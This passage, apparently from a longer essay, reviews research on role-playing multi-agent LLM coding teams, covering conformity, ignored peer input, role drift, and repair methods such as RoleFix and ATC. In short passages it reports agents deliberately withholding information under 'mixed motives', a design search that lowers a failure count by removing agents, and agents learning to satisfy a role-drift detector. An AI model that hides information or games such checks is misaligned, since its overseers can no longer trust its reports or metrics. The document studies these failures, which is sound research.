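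Mixing strong and weak models can create correlations too. Even if losing the history had no effect on whether agents ignored one another within each row of the table above, pooling the 400 runs would still produce a correlation of about 0.18, because CodeLlama often did both and Qwen rarely did either. The published correlations probably come from a different mix of runs, since the same calculation gives about 0.15 for ignored input and role disobedience, which doesn't match the published figure.

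Withholding correlates most strongly with role disobedience, at 0.35. This is not good evidence of departmental behaviour, because an agent devoted to its function should stay in its role, and here withholding accompanies leaving it. HyperAgent's Navigator, which kept its proposed fix to itself, fits this pattern. The correlation may also come partly from runs in which the judge marked almost everything.

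### Misjudging what colleagues know

Cemri and colleagues suggest that agents are poor at judging what information other agents need. They call this a collapse of "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others know and want. They argue that standard message formats won't be enough to fix it, because the failures occur even when agents in the same system write to each other in plain language. They recommend improving the content of messages and training models to infer what other agents need.

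This explains the failed login well, because the phone agent needed to realise that the supervisor had not read the documentation. It explains the painter problem less well, since the agent in that case had all the information it needed and only had to compare two numbers.

Agents might also withhold information deliberately. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes poor theory of mind from "mixed motives", where agents pursue their own targets at the organisation's expense and may hide information to do so. A trace could look the same in both cases. One clue is whether the agent stood to gain from withholding the information. The phone agent gained nothing from repeated login errors.

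Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied coordination more directly in *CooperBench*. They gave pairs of coding agents 652 tasks based on real open-source software. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same program, and the two features were compatible but often required changes to the same code. Each agent worked on its own copy and could not see its partner's feature description or edits. The agents could message each other at any time, and a message appeared in the partner's context at the partner's next step. CooperBench then merged their work and ran the tests for both features.

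Both agents in a pair ran on the same model. GPT-5 completed 315 tasks when one agent wrote both features but only 183 when two agents shared the work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 307 to 168. The agents spent up to 20% of their steps on communication, which reduced conflicts between edits, but GPT-5's success rate was about 28% with or without it. In one case, two agents agreed on who would edit which lines, so their edits fitted together, but the program still failed because they never discussed the values their code should use.

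Khatua and colleagues then read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42% of them, one agent had clearly said what it was doing and the other carried on as if it had not. For example, two agents told each other their plans for a shared set of filters, and one then went ahead as if its partner's code would not exist. This is close to ignored peer input. In another 32%, agents broke commitments. For example, one agent promised a check at particular lines and later reported it as finished, but the merged code did not contain it. The remaining 26% were communication failures, including unanswered questions.

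The 42% is a share of failed runs on tasks designed to require coordination, and people assigned one main cause to each run, so it can't be compared directly with MAST's 1.9%. But it does show that agents on much stronger models than CodeLlama still fail to use what their partners tell them. The study's models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

As an alternative to poor theory of mind, Khatua and colleagues hypothesize that models learn in training to be cautious about claims they can't verify. That caution is sensible when a user might be trying to mislead them, but an agent working in a pair has to rely on claims about code it can't see. A cautious agent might therefore understand its partner's message and still not act on it. One way to test this would be to let each agent inspect its partner's code. If distrust is the problem, agents should then start to take their partner's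 work into account. They should improve less if they are instead poor at working out what the code means for their own task.

### Giving way to a wrong colleague

Agents can also give too much weight to what other agents say. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) had groups of three agents answer questions, read one another's answers and reasoning, and revise their own answers over two rounds. The majority answer became the group's final answer. The agents ran on three small models, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Some groups used copies of one model, and others used a mix.

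Discussion often made the groups less accurate. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the accuracy of three copies of Mistral fell from 33.6% to 24.4%. Three copies of Llama fell from 61.6% to 57.8%, while three copies of GPT-4o-mini hardly changed. More agents switched from a right answer to a wrong one than the reverse. An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent agreed with it. Wynn and colleagues also told the agents that they would receive a payoff only for correct answers, but this did not significantly reduce the harmful changes and in many cases increased them.

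These results don't prove that agents conform for the sake of agreement. The prompt asked them to use the other agents' reasoning as "additional advice" and give an updated answer, which invites changes. An agent that was the only one with the right answer may also have been less certain of it, and might have changed its answer without any discussion.

*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compares copies of one model that debate each other with copies that revise their answers alone. In one comparison, working alone gave 65.3% accuracy and debate gave 62.0%. On GSM-Hard, a set of maths problems, agents running on Ministral-3-8B abandoned a correct answer 70% of the time after seeing their peers' reasoning. But the paper attributes some of the damage from debate to the longer context, regardless of what the peers wrote. An agent that seems to defer to its peers may therefore only have lost track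 of its own argument.

Copies of one model can also appear to conform when they only share a blind spot. If a programmer and a reviewer independently miss the same bug, neither has deferred to the other. Reid and colleagues call such failures monoculture collapse and treat them as a separate problem. To distinguish them from conformity, researchers need each agent's answer from before it saw the others' answers, which the debate experiments record.

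Earlier findings summarised in *CONCAT* (2026) suggest that larger models conform less and that models with confident first answers are better at resisting peers who are wrong. *CONCAT* draws partly on *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), which introduced a benchmark for conformity among agents. It also criticises such experiments for mostly showing agents either unanimous or carefully controlled opposition, whereas agents in practice receive a mixture of right and wrong answers.

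Poor judgment of arguments may lead agents both to ignore correct colleagues and to obey wrong ones. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that agents in the minority were better at keeping a right answer than at correcting a wrong one, which it interprets as a bias towards their first position when a majority isn't pressuring them. It also found that weaker models were poor at judging the quality of their peers' arguments. Such a model will sometimes keep its own error, as in the painter problem, and sometimes adopt another agent's.

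*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found both premature agreement and ignored corrections in conversations between agents. It examined only discussions that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show how often agents ignore a correction and still reach the right answer.

### Does the role make a difference?

None of these experiments shows whether a reviewer ignores other agents more than a programmer does. MAST's labels don't record which agent failed. The debaters in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* all had the same system prompt, which told them to be helpful assistants. The agents in *CooperBench* had role prompts that differed only in name, feature and plan. In some successful runs they divided the work between themselves, but this was rare.

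There are reasons to expect an agent's role to have some effect. Reid and colleagues consider conformity more likely when no agent has the job of criticising or verifying claims. That is a judgement about risk, not an experimental result, but it suggests that a reviewer's prompt might make an agent less willing to give way. The prompt could also make the agent more likely to dismiss a correct reply from the programmer. Agents in different roles may also have different information. In AppWorld, only the phone agent had the documentation, so only it could withhold the username format. A difference between roles could therefore come from what each agent knows, even if the role prompts themselves have no effect.

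A judge also needs to be told which messages each role is supposed to read. Otherwise, it could count the messages that MetaGPT's Architect skips by design and overstate how often Architects ignore information.

Researchers could adapt existing conformity experiments to test whether roles affect conformity. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) borrows a design from the psychologist Solomon Asch, whose human participants gave in to a unanimous wrong group in about 32% of critical trials. The model sees seven previous participants all choose the same wrong answer, then chooses its own. Other versions add labels identifying the participants. Researchers could replace these labels with job titles, give the model different role prompts, and include cases where the group is right.

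A test for role loyalty would also need to vary how the message affects the agent's role. Suppose a programmer correctly tells a reviewer either that the code has another fault or that the code is finished and needs no further review. A reviewer that handles information poorly should ignore both messages about equally often. If the reviewer accepted the first but repeatedly ignored the second, even when the evidence was equally clear, this would suggest it was protecting its role.

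## What role prompts change in the work

The first test for durable functional divergence, called difference, is whether an agent's behaviour varies with its role. One way to check is to remove the roles and compare the resulting software. ChatDev and MetaGPT each reported a version of this experiment in 2023, and both concluded that roles matter a great deal. Later experiments with bare job titles, or with one agent playing every part, found much smaller effects. The results conflict less than they seem to, because each experiment removed something different.

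### ChatDev without its roles

Qian and colleagues scored each version of ChatDev, running on GPT-3.5, by multiplying three measures:

quality = completeness × executability × consistency.

Completeness is the share of programs that have no placeholders, and executability is the share that run. Consistency measures how closely the code matches the request in meaning. A model turns the code and the request into vectors, or lists of numbers, and the score is high when the two vectors point in similar directions.

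| Version of ChatDev | Completeness | Executability | Consistency | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.8021 | 0.3953 |
| Roles removed from all prompts | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.7385 | 0.2212 |
| Assistant's questions removed | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.7983 | 0.3094 |
| Stopped after the first version of the code | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.7958 | 0.2512 |
| Stopped after code completion | 0.625 | 0.74 | 0.7978 | 0.3690 |
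| Stopped after review | 0.575 | 0.81 | 0.7980 | 0.3717 |

Removing the roles lowered quality more than any other change, mostly because far fewer programs ran. (The three measures in that row multiply to 0.2313, so one of the printed figures must be slightly off, but the row would still come last.)

The teams without roles did worse than one might expect from losing good reviewers and testers alone. Teams with roles that stopped after the first version of the code produced a running program 77% of the time. Teams without roles did so only 58% of the time, even though they went on to completion, review and system test. Removing the role prompts must have harmed the first version of the code, the later repairs, or both.

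The measures also leave out much of what a client would care about. A calculator that adds when the user presses "multiply" can be complete and executable, with code that resembles the request.

The deleted text included instructions as well as job titles, as the two examples in the first section show. "Prefer GUI design" is a product requirement that the client could have put in the request. "Careful reviewer for bug detection" specifies what the agent should look for, which would probably help an agent with any title. Since the experiment removed titles and instructions together, it can't show how much each contributed. Losing the preference for graphical programs is unlikely to explain the fall in executability, because command-line programs usually depend on fewer libraries and are easier to run.

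Another limitation is that the result measures the product's quality, while the difference test is about the agents. Role prompts could raise quality by making every agent a more careful programmer, without making the agents any more different from one another. The reviewer dialogues mentioned in the first section are better evidence of difference, though they come without counts.

### Adding roles to MetaGPT

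Hong and colleagues instead started with only an Engineer and added other roles. They had people score the programs from 1 (failure) to 4 (flawless) and count the corrections each one needed.

| Roles in the team | Lines of code | Corrections by a person | Executability (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 83 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Engineer, Product Manager | 112 | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| Engineer, Product Manager, Architect | 143 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
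| Engineer, Product Manager, Project Manager | 205 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| All four | 191 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

The full team cost $1.385 per project, compared with $0.915 for the Engineer alone. The improvements are large for an extra 47 cents, but they are averages over only two tasks. The scores are also hard to reconcile with the number of corrections, since programs rated flawless still needed 2.5 corrections on average.

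Each added role brought another call to the model and another document for the Engineer to read. A list of files and interfaces makes the Engineer's job easier, whichever role wrote it. Hong and colleagues could have tested whether separate roles matter by having the Engineer write the requirements and the design itself before coding. If that worked as well, the benefit would come from planning in writing, and the Architect's separate identity would add nothing.

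The QA Engineer is missing from the comparison, so the table gives no evidence on whether a tester finds what a programmer missed.

### Job titles on their own

In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) came close to testing the effect of a role's title alone. They gave nine open models from four families 2,410 multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to computer science. Some prompts contained only the question, while others began with a sentence such as "You are a lawyer" or "You are talking to a lawyer". The 162 roles included occupations, family members and kinds of AI system.

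None of the 162 roles did significantly better than no role. Most made no significant difference, and some lowered accuracy. Two of the models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B, were insensitive to every role. Roles that matched the subject of the question did slightly better than ones that didn't.

Choosing the best role for each question after the fact raised accuracy considerably, but it would do so even if roles only added noise, because at least one of 162 attempts is likely to be right by luck. Zheng and colleagues tried several methods of predicting the best role in advance, and these often did no better than picking one at random. They conclude that the effect of a role may be largely random.

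This is consistent with the ChatDev result. A multiple-choice question has one right answer, and the title "lawyer" adds no legal knowledge to the model. A request for a game leaves many choices open, such as whether it has windows and buttons, and a role prompt can settle some of them. So a role prompt can greatly change the kind of program an agent writes without making the agent any better at programming.

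Other studies also find that personas, the characters a prompt asks a model to take on, change behaviour more reliably than they improve it. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, gave 162 personas to seven models. Because any change of wording alters a model's output a little, they compared the personas with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". On all five datasets and in every model, answers varied more between personas than between paraphrases, so the personas had an effect beyond that of rewording.

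*Principled Personas* (2025) found more benefit from expert personas than Zheng and colleagues did. The personas often helped or made no difference, though they occasionally did harm. Irrelevant details such as a name or a favourite colour frequently lowered performance, even in the largest models. MetaGPT includes a name in every agent's profile, and this finding suggests that the names may lower the agents' performance.

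### One agent playing every part

A team of agents could also be useful because its members are separate, each with its own prompt and its own view of the work. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) tests this by having one agent play all the roles in a single conversation. When the workflow reaches the reviewer's turn, for example, the program adds the reviewer's role prompt to the end of the conversation and the same agent continues.

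The paper begins with a short proof. A model's output depends on its weights, its role prompt and the text it can see. If these, the tools and the random choices are all the same, the output is the same whether the program calls the next step a new agent or another turn of the old one. The proof is almost trivial, but it confirms that copies of a model differ only in what lies outside it.

Unlike in the proof, the single agent in the experiment keeps the whole conversation, so when it acts as the reviewer it can read everything it wrote as the programmer. Separate agents would see only what the workflow passed on. The experiment therefore tests whether separate contexts help.

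Replacing the team with a single agent made little difference. The paper compared the two on GPT-4o mini, using two sets of automatically designed workflows and six public benchmarks. With the set called OneFlow, the single agent matched or slightly beat the team on all six, by at most 0.7 points. With the other set, AFlow, the single agent scored a point higher than the team on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, and tied on another coding benchmark. It scored 0.7 to 3.7 points lower on the mathematics and question-answering benchmarks. With the small open model Qwen-3 8B, AFlow scored 86.8% on HumanEval with the team and 90.5% with the single agent.

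The single agent was also usually cheaper, because the model can reuse its stored computations on text it has already read instead of repeating them for each new agent. On one set of school maths problems, the estimated cost of the AFlow workflow fell from $1.13 to $0.70 with a single agent. The savings estimated for GPT-4o mini assume ideal reuse of the stored computations.

These results are evidence against the value of separate copies, but not against roles, because the single agent still received every role prompt in the prescribed order. The same table includes a method closer to a test of personas, MultiPersona, in which a model plays several characters that collaborate on an answer. On five of the six benchmarks, its average score is identical to that of the model simply reasoning step by step. Five exact ties look more like a copying error than a sign that the characters added nothing.

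The benchmark tasks are also much smaller than a software project. Qian and colleagues discarded old dialogue partly to avoid overloading agents with information, which is rarely a risk when a task fits in one function. On the larger coding tasks in the *CooperBench* experiments described in the previous section, however, one agent did much better than two copies sharing the work.

### Does a copy catch what the programmer missed?

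Review is where separate agents should help most, since a second reader can notice what the first one overlooked. How much it helps depends on how often the two overlook the same things. Suppose that the programmer overlooks a given fault with probability p and the reviewer with probability q. If ρ is the correlation between their lapses, the fault survives both with probability

pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).

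With p and q both at 30%, an independent reviewer (ρ = 0) reduces the fault rate from 30% to 9%. With ρ = 0.5, the rate falls only to 19.5%, and a reviewer with exactly the same lapses (ρ = 1) leaves it at 30%.

Even different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choices among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, the judge gave weaker models too much credit, because it accepted any wrong answer that it would have chosen itself.

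Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten LLM judges. They estimate that the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The usual formula for n equally correlated measurements, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), gives the same figure. The errors of copies of one model are probably more correlated. If their correlation were 0.5, ten copies would provide less information than two independent judges, so a unanimous vote by ten reviewers built from one model would be weak evidence that the code is sound.

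#### A fresh context

A reviewer copy does have one advantage over a programmer that checks its own work, because it hasn't just written the code. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models judge actions as safer and more correct when they believe they took them. The bias was strongest when a model evaluated something it had just generated. Song's *Cross-Context Review* (2026) describes a similar pattern in everyday use, where a model asked to check its own output suggests formatting changes and minor improvements but rarely catches serious errors. The paper recommends reviewing in a new session and reports that this found more errors.

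The advantage shrank when Song went back over the data. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, used 30 Korean-language pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written them all, and each contained five planted errors. Reviewers received an F1 score, which combines the share of planted errors they found (recall) with the share of their findings that matched a planted error (precision):

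F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Claude scored 27.1% when it reviewed its work in the original session and 28.6% in a fresh one, which is not a significant difference. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%, significantly lower than the review in a fresh session.

Song also measured the overlap between the errors that two reviews found, dividing the number found by both by the number found by either. The overlap was 52% between two fresh sessions of Claude and 60% between a fresh session and an original one. It was lower, at 37% to 46%, between reviews by Claude and reviews by models from other companies. So a fresh context did not noticeably change which errors Claude found, but a different model found somewhat different ones.

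The gain from a second review shows the same pattern. The first fresh Claude session found 56 of the 150 errors. Adding a second fresh Claude session raised the total to 64, while adding a GPT-5.4 review instead raised it to 85. But GPT-5.4 alone found 64, as many as the two Claude sessions together, and two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than one by each model. GPT-5.4 may therefore have added more because it was a better reviewer, not because it was a different model. On the ten pieces of code, a fresh Claude session had the highest score of all the reviewers.

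The study has serious weaknesses, which Song acknowledges. The Claude sessions left no raw output, only summaries that another session transcribed. Song excluded one run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files. The fresh reviewers also did not see the original request, so the comparison changed two things at once. Perhaps most important for reviewer copies, Claude itself seems to have planted the errors as instructed, and these may be easier or harder for it to find than errors it makes by accident.

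#### Real mistakes

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, used programs that had passed or failed hidden tests instead of programs with planted errors. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each wrote solutions to 116 competitive programming problems. A reviewer then received the problem and the draft and returned a final program. The reviewer could not run any code.

| Writer | Reviewer | Passed before review | Passed after review | Drafts repaired | Drafts broken |
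|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

GPT-5.5 repaired 21 of its own 33 failed drafts, so a reviewer with the same weights as the writer can evidently still find the writer's mistakes. Many of those mistakes must have been lapses that the model could correct on another reading, not gaps in its knowledge.

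Self-review brought Opus 4.7 no net improvement. Xiang and colleagues suggest that Opus had already checked its work while writing, since it took 86 seconds per problem, compared with 39 for GPT-5.5. If so, a copy of the model acting as reviewer mainly does the checking that the programmer skipped, and a model that thinks longer at the start can do without one. But Opus also left only ten failed drafts for the reviewer to fix, presumably on the hardest problems.

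The bottom row of the table is evidence against simply preferring a different model as the reviewer. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Opus's programs, it broke far more of them than it repaired. In one case it replaced a working method with one that failed. Opus's reviews gave the best result for GPT-5.5's drafts, but that result was still slightly worse than Opus working alone. On this evidence, a reviewer's skill matters more than whether it is a copy of the model that wrote the draft.

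The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reviewing role either. The prompt required a complete final program, so the reviewer was free to write its own solution. Some of the 21 repairs might have come from GPT-5.5 having a second try. A control in which GPT-5.5 solved each problem again without seeing the first draft would show how many.

Broken drafts suggest a different weakness from rubber-stamping. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that when models judge whether code meets its requirements, they accept some faulty code but also systematically overcorrect, objecting to code that is correct. This overcorrection could simply result from a prompt that asks for faults when the code has none. It also appears when a model judges isolated pieces of code, with no project to delay and no colleague to overrule, so it is not necessarily a sign that a reviewer is defending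 its function.

### Planners, workers and judges in 2026

In 2023, software-company agent systems wrote small programs in minutes. By January 2026, developers were running teams of agents for weeks. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes how Cursor, which makes a programming tool, ran hundreds of agents at once on a single project and produced more than a million lines of code. The aim was to build a web browser, according to Fortune (2026).

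According to *Scale Agents with Planners and Workers for Week-Long Coding*, a summary of the project, Cursor first gave all the agents equal status and let them coordinate among themselves. An agent could lock whatever it was changing so that no other agent could change it at the same time. Agents held locks too long or failed to release them, and twenty agents did only as much work as two or three. A looser system of checks removed some of these delays, but the agents then avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe edits, and none took responsibility for a whole feature.

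Cursor then divided the work into roles. Planners explore what needs doing and create tasks, sometimes with the help of sub-planners, and workers carry the tasks out. According to ZenML's *LLMOps database*, workers do not coordinate with each other or deal with the wider project. At the end of each cycle, a judge decides whether to continue. The next cycle starts fresh, which helps counter drift and tunnel vision. Willison (2026) compares the arrangement to the sub-agents in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

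These roles clearly changed what agents did. In the first version, for example, the agents were timid. Each was one of hundreds of equals and could always leave the hard problem to someone else. A worker has only one task, which is enough to explain why it tackles that task without assuming that the model's inclinations changed.

The project was described in an engineering report and was not a controlled experiment. Cursor changed the agents' instructions, what they could see and how they shared the code, so it is unclear which change caused the improvement. The roles mostly specify which decisions an agent makes and when, with less characterization than ChatDev gives its chief executive or art designer. This fits the persona studies, which give little reason to expect that giving an agent a character would help much.

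### Prompt, context and compiler

ChatDev and MetaGPT also allow a rough comparison between reading code and running it. In ChatDev, the review raised quality from 0.3690 to 0.3717, and the system test then raised it to 0.3953. The gain from the test was almost nine times the gain from the review, but still much smaller than the loss from removing the roles.

In MetaGPT, letting the Engineer run its code and correct the errors raised the share of tasks solved by 4.2 percentage points on HumanEval and 5.4 on MBPP, another set of short Python tasks. This change gave the existing Engineer one more tool and didn't require a new role.

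No experiment has varied the prompt, the context and the tools separately in one system, so their effects can be ranked only loosely. In ChatDev on GPT-3.5, the role text added 30 points of executability, while the system test with the compiler added 7. Most of the 30 probably came from the text's instructions to agents, since bare titles achieve little elsewhere. The evidence is weakest for a fresh context. It made no significant difference in Song's review sessions, and separate contexts added almost nothing on short coding tasks. GPT-5.5 did improve its results by reviewing its own drafts, but it had a new instruction and a second attempt as well as a fresh context, so the gain can't be attributed to the context alone.

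While their role prompts are in place, a programmer agent and a reviewer agent will do different things with the same function, because their prompts ask for different things. There is much less evidence that they know or notice different things. Human firms have a second person check the work mainly because that person may know or notice something the first did not.

Current models may need less of this instruction than GPT-3.5 did, since they are more likely to check their work without being told. A compiler should stay useful for longer, because it supplies information the model may lack. If a library renamed a function after the model's training ended, the programmer will use the old name and a reviewer built from the same model will probably approve it, but the first attempt to run the program will produce an error.

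## What brings agents back into role

Developers have tried to keep agents in role by rewriting their prompts, changing who may end the work, making agents name their role in every message, and correcting messages before other agents read them. Each repair depends less than the one before on the agent following its original instructions. A repair that works may indicate what the system had been missing.

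### A chief executive with the last word

Cemri and colleagues saw ChatDev's product officer close discussions too early, so they changed the chief executive's prompt to give that role the authority to end conversations. They also told the agents that check the work to look for edge cases specific to the task, such as division by zero for a calculator.

With the new prompts, ChatDev completed 11 of 32 programming tasks (34.4%), up from 8 (25.0%). The tasks were small, such as a two-player chess game for the terminal and a body mass index calculator.

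If the gain came from the chief executive's new authority, the original problem was an incomplete job description rather than an agent that resisted its job. But the second change could also explain the gain, since more careful checking improves a program whichever agent does it. The workflow may also have changed along with the prompt. Cemri and colleagues credit the 9.4-point gain to better role specifications alone in one place, and in another to a workflow adjustment that gave the chief executive the final say. That adjustment could work even if the product officer ignored its prompt.

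### A technology officer who must sign off

The next repair changed the workflow. ChatDev normally goes through each stage once, and a review can end while the reviewer still has objections. In the changed version, work goes back for revision until the chief technology officer confirms that all reviews are satisfied or the limit on rounds is reached. This version completed 13 of the 32 tasks (40.6%).

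The new workflow can help even if the reviewer follows its prompt no better than before. The reviewer may already have been raising the right objections, but the old workflow let the programmer leave them unresolved. The new workflow also gives the programmer more attempts. Giving ChatDev the same number of extra rounds without requiring anyone's approval could separate the effect of the extra attempts from that of the required approval. Elsewhere, Cemri and colleagues attribute the 15.6-point gain to a new step that checks the program against the task's overall objective, so the sign-off may not have been the only addition.

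Neither repair improved results on HumanEval much. Success rose from 89.6% to 90.3% with the new prompts and to 91.5% with the new workflow, gains of about one and three problems out of 164. Each problem requires only one short function, so the chief executive and chief technology officer agents have little to decide.

### Could the gains be luck?

Differences of three and five tasks out of 32 are small enough to arise by chance. If we treat the versions as separate samples, the 95% interval for the effect runs from a loss of 13 percentage points to a gain of 32 for the new prompts, and from a loss of 7 to a gain of 38 for the new workflow.

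Both versions attempted the same tasks, so a paired comparison is fairer. It considers only the tasks on which the two versions differ. If a change really had no effect, each of those tasks would be equally likely to switch from failure to success or the reverse. In the best case for the new prompts, three tasks switched to success and none switched back. The probability of three switches all going the same way is

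2 × (1/2)³ = 25%.

If five tasks switched to success in the new workflow and none switched back, the probability of a result at least this lopsided by chance is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. If six switched to success and one switched back, also a net gain of five, the probability is 12.5%. Neither figure meets the usual 5% threshold. A researcher who had ruled out in advance that the workflow could do harm would halve both, lowering the first to about 3%.

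The workflow probably helped, but the evidence is weak, and the two-task difference between the workflow and the prompts doesn't justify ranking one above the other. Cemri and colleagues don't consider the improvements substantial.

Their experiment with AG2 is more reliable because they ran each version six times on 200 maths exercises. A clearer prompt with a section on verification raised accuracy from 84.75% to 89.75% with GPT-4, and from 84.25% to 89.00% with GPT-4o. They also tried a new team of a Problem Solver, a Coder and a Verifier, in which only the Verifier could end the conversation. This team reached 88.83% with GPT-4o but only 85.50% with GPT-4, which was not a significant improvement.

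*Let the Barbarians In* (2025) describes an automated search that repeatedly altered a multi-agent system and scored each version by how few MAST failures a judge found. The original system completed 40% of a set of programming tasks. Success rose to 47% when the search could change the agents' definitions and how they communicated, and to 53% when it could add new verification steps. When it could also change the number and types of agents, success fell to 30%, possibly because a design can improve its score by removing agents that might fail at coordination, even if the team needs them. A low count of role violations is a poor target for the same reason, since removing a reviewer also removes any violations it might have committed.

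### Making an agent name its role

The third repair changes the form of each message but not the workflow. In the echoing study, Shekkizhar and colleagues required every reply to have a "role" field, which briefly describes the agent's identity, and a "message" field, which contains its answer. The harness passes only the message to the other agent. An agent playing a hotel customer might write "customer looking for a room" in the role field and ask for a lower price in the message field.

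With this format, agents echoed in about 9% of conversations. The format gives the model no new information, since the role prompt was already in its context, but it puts the role description immediately before the message, and a language model chooses each word based on the words before it. If this is why the format works, the agents that echoed had not lost their roles entirely, since they could still state the role when asked and stating it helped them act on it.

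The 9% rate covers only GPT and Claude Sonnet models, so it is not comparable with the study's highest rates. Shekkizhar and colleagues left out the Gemini models, which had trouble combining tools with structured output. Gemini-2.5-Flash had echoed more than any other model. Required formats can also cause failures, as in AgentVerse's recruitment step. *MASLab* reports similar errors in two other multi-agent methods.

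Reminders can also backfire, as Shekkizhar and colleagues found in an earlier attempt. Every few turns, the harness added an agent's identity instruction to the end of that agent's most recent message in the conversation history. Agents began to copy the reminder into their replies. One customer agent acted as the hotel, telling it that "your reservation for Room 103 is confirmed" and offering further help, and then added a heading about its identity and the line "You are a customer agent."

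Unlike the successful format, the failed reminder came after the message instead of before it, came from the harness instead of the agent, and leaked into the conversation. Moving the role field to the end of the reply would test whether the order matters. If echoing stayed at 9%, the benefit would have to come from something other than the order, such as having to follow a fixed format.

### RoleFix: declare, check, reassign

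A role field can be wrong, and the echoing study had no check for this. *Detecting and Repairing Role Drift in Multi-Agent Collaboration with Lightweight Protocols* (2026), a preprint without peer review, presents RoleFix, a system that adds such a check. Each agent must declare its role, what it will deliver that turn, and what it needs from other agents. A program then checks that the fields are present, that the agent's words suit its role, and that the dependencies make sense. In unclear cases, which were 23% of turns, a language model judges whether the message fits the role.

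When RoleFix detects a lapse, it prompts the agent with a description of the error and an instruction to reflect and try again. After repeated lapses, it restores the project's last good state and gives the task to whichever role suits it. If a reviewer keeps writing code, for example, the programmer gets the coding task. This changes who does the work, but the reviewer may be as likely to write code as before.

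In the test, teams of a planner, a coder, a reviewer and a tester, all running on GPT-4, attempted 100 software tasks and 50 research tasks. RoleFix raised their success rate from 52.3% to 76.1% and reduced turns with a lapse from 18.7 to 6.1 per task.

Besides role disobedience, RoleFix counts duplicated work, conflicting decisions and unproductive debates as lapses. If the planner chooses Python and the coder writes Java, that is a lapse even though both are doing their own jobs. If each agent wrote once in each of the ten rounds, 18.7 lapses would equal almost half the number of turns, which suggests how broad the definition is.

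It is also unclear how much each part contributed. According to the preprint, the declared fields reduced lapses by 33.7%, detection reduced them by a further 28.2%, and repair by another 31.5%, all measured against the original system. These figures add up to 93.4%, but the total reduction was 67.4%. They are consistent with that total if each percentage is instead measured against the previous version, in which case lapses fell from 18.7 to 12.4, then 8.9, then 6.1. The declared fields would then account for half of the improvement, which agrees with the echoing study.

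It's harder to explain why detection without repair would reduce lapses. A detector that only observes shouldn't change the agents' behaviour, so either this version must have done something more or the difference comes from variation between runs. The two success rates also don't correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 150. They could be averages over repeated runs, but the preprint doesn't describe any.

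The detector had an F1 score of 0.85 on labelled examples, compared with 0.64 for the rules alone and 0.77 for the language model alone. If its precision and recall were equal, it would miss about one in seven lapses, and about one in seven of its alarms would be false. If the same detector counted the lapses in the main test, the fall to 6.1 partly reflects agents learning to satisfy the detector.

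### ATC: scoring how far a message strays

*ATC* (Maliha, Pramanik and Jha, 2026) presents a system that scores every message before the other agents see it. A text encoder turns the message and its context into a unit vector, z. The system builds a region for each role in the same space, using a description of the role and examples of messages that suit it.

ATC measures how much of z lies outside the agent's own region, and how much lies inside the regions of the other roles:

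D_out = ‖(I − P)z‖² and D_leak = ‖Qz‖².

Here Pz is the part of z that fits the agent's own role, and Qz is the part that fits the others. In a simplified case with only two roles, reviewing and programming are directions at right angles. A reviewer's message with the vector (0.8, 0.6) points mostly towards reviewing but partly towards programming, so its D_out and D_leak are both 0.6² = 0.36.

Two further terms concern what the message does. D_ling is high if the agent performs speech acts that its role doesn't allow, such as delegating work. D_logic counts breaches of a written contract, which lists what the role must and must not do. The total score is

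E = D_out + D_leak + 0.5 D_ling + 0.75 D_logic.

ATC then looks for a new vector inside the agent's own region that stays close to the original and avoids the other regions. A language model rewrites the message with this vector as its target, and ATC scores the result. In one example, a Memory-Writer, whose job is to store information, wrote that the user should choose option B because it was cheaper. After the correction, it offered to store the fact that option B had the lowest cost.

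Maliha and colleagues compared ATC with simpler controls, including a role field and a fixed workflow like MetaGPT's. One of their tests used ten agents built from one model, which makes it the closest of these comparisons to a software-company system.

| Control | Software bugs fixed | Turns in role | Enterprise tasks completed | Turns in role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role prompts only | 31.8% | 68.7% | 61.3% | 72.6% |
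| Role field in every message | 33.9% | 74.5% | 64.7% | 78.9% |
| Fixed workflow | 36.9% | 78.6% | 68.1% | 82.6% |
| ATC | 42.3% | 88.7% | 74.6% | 91.8% |

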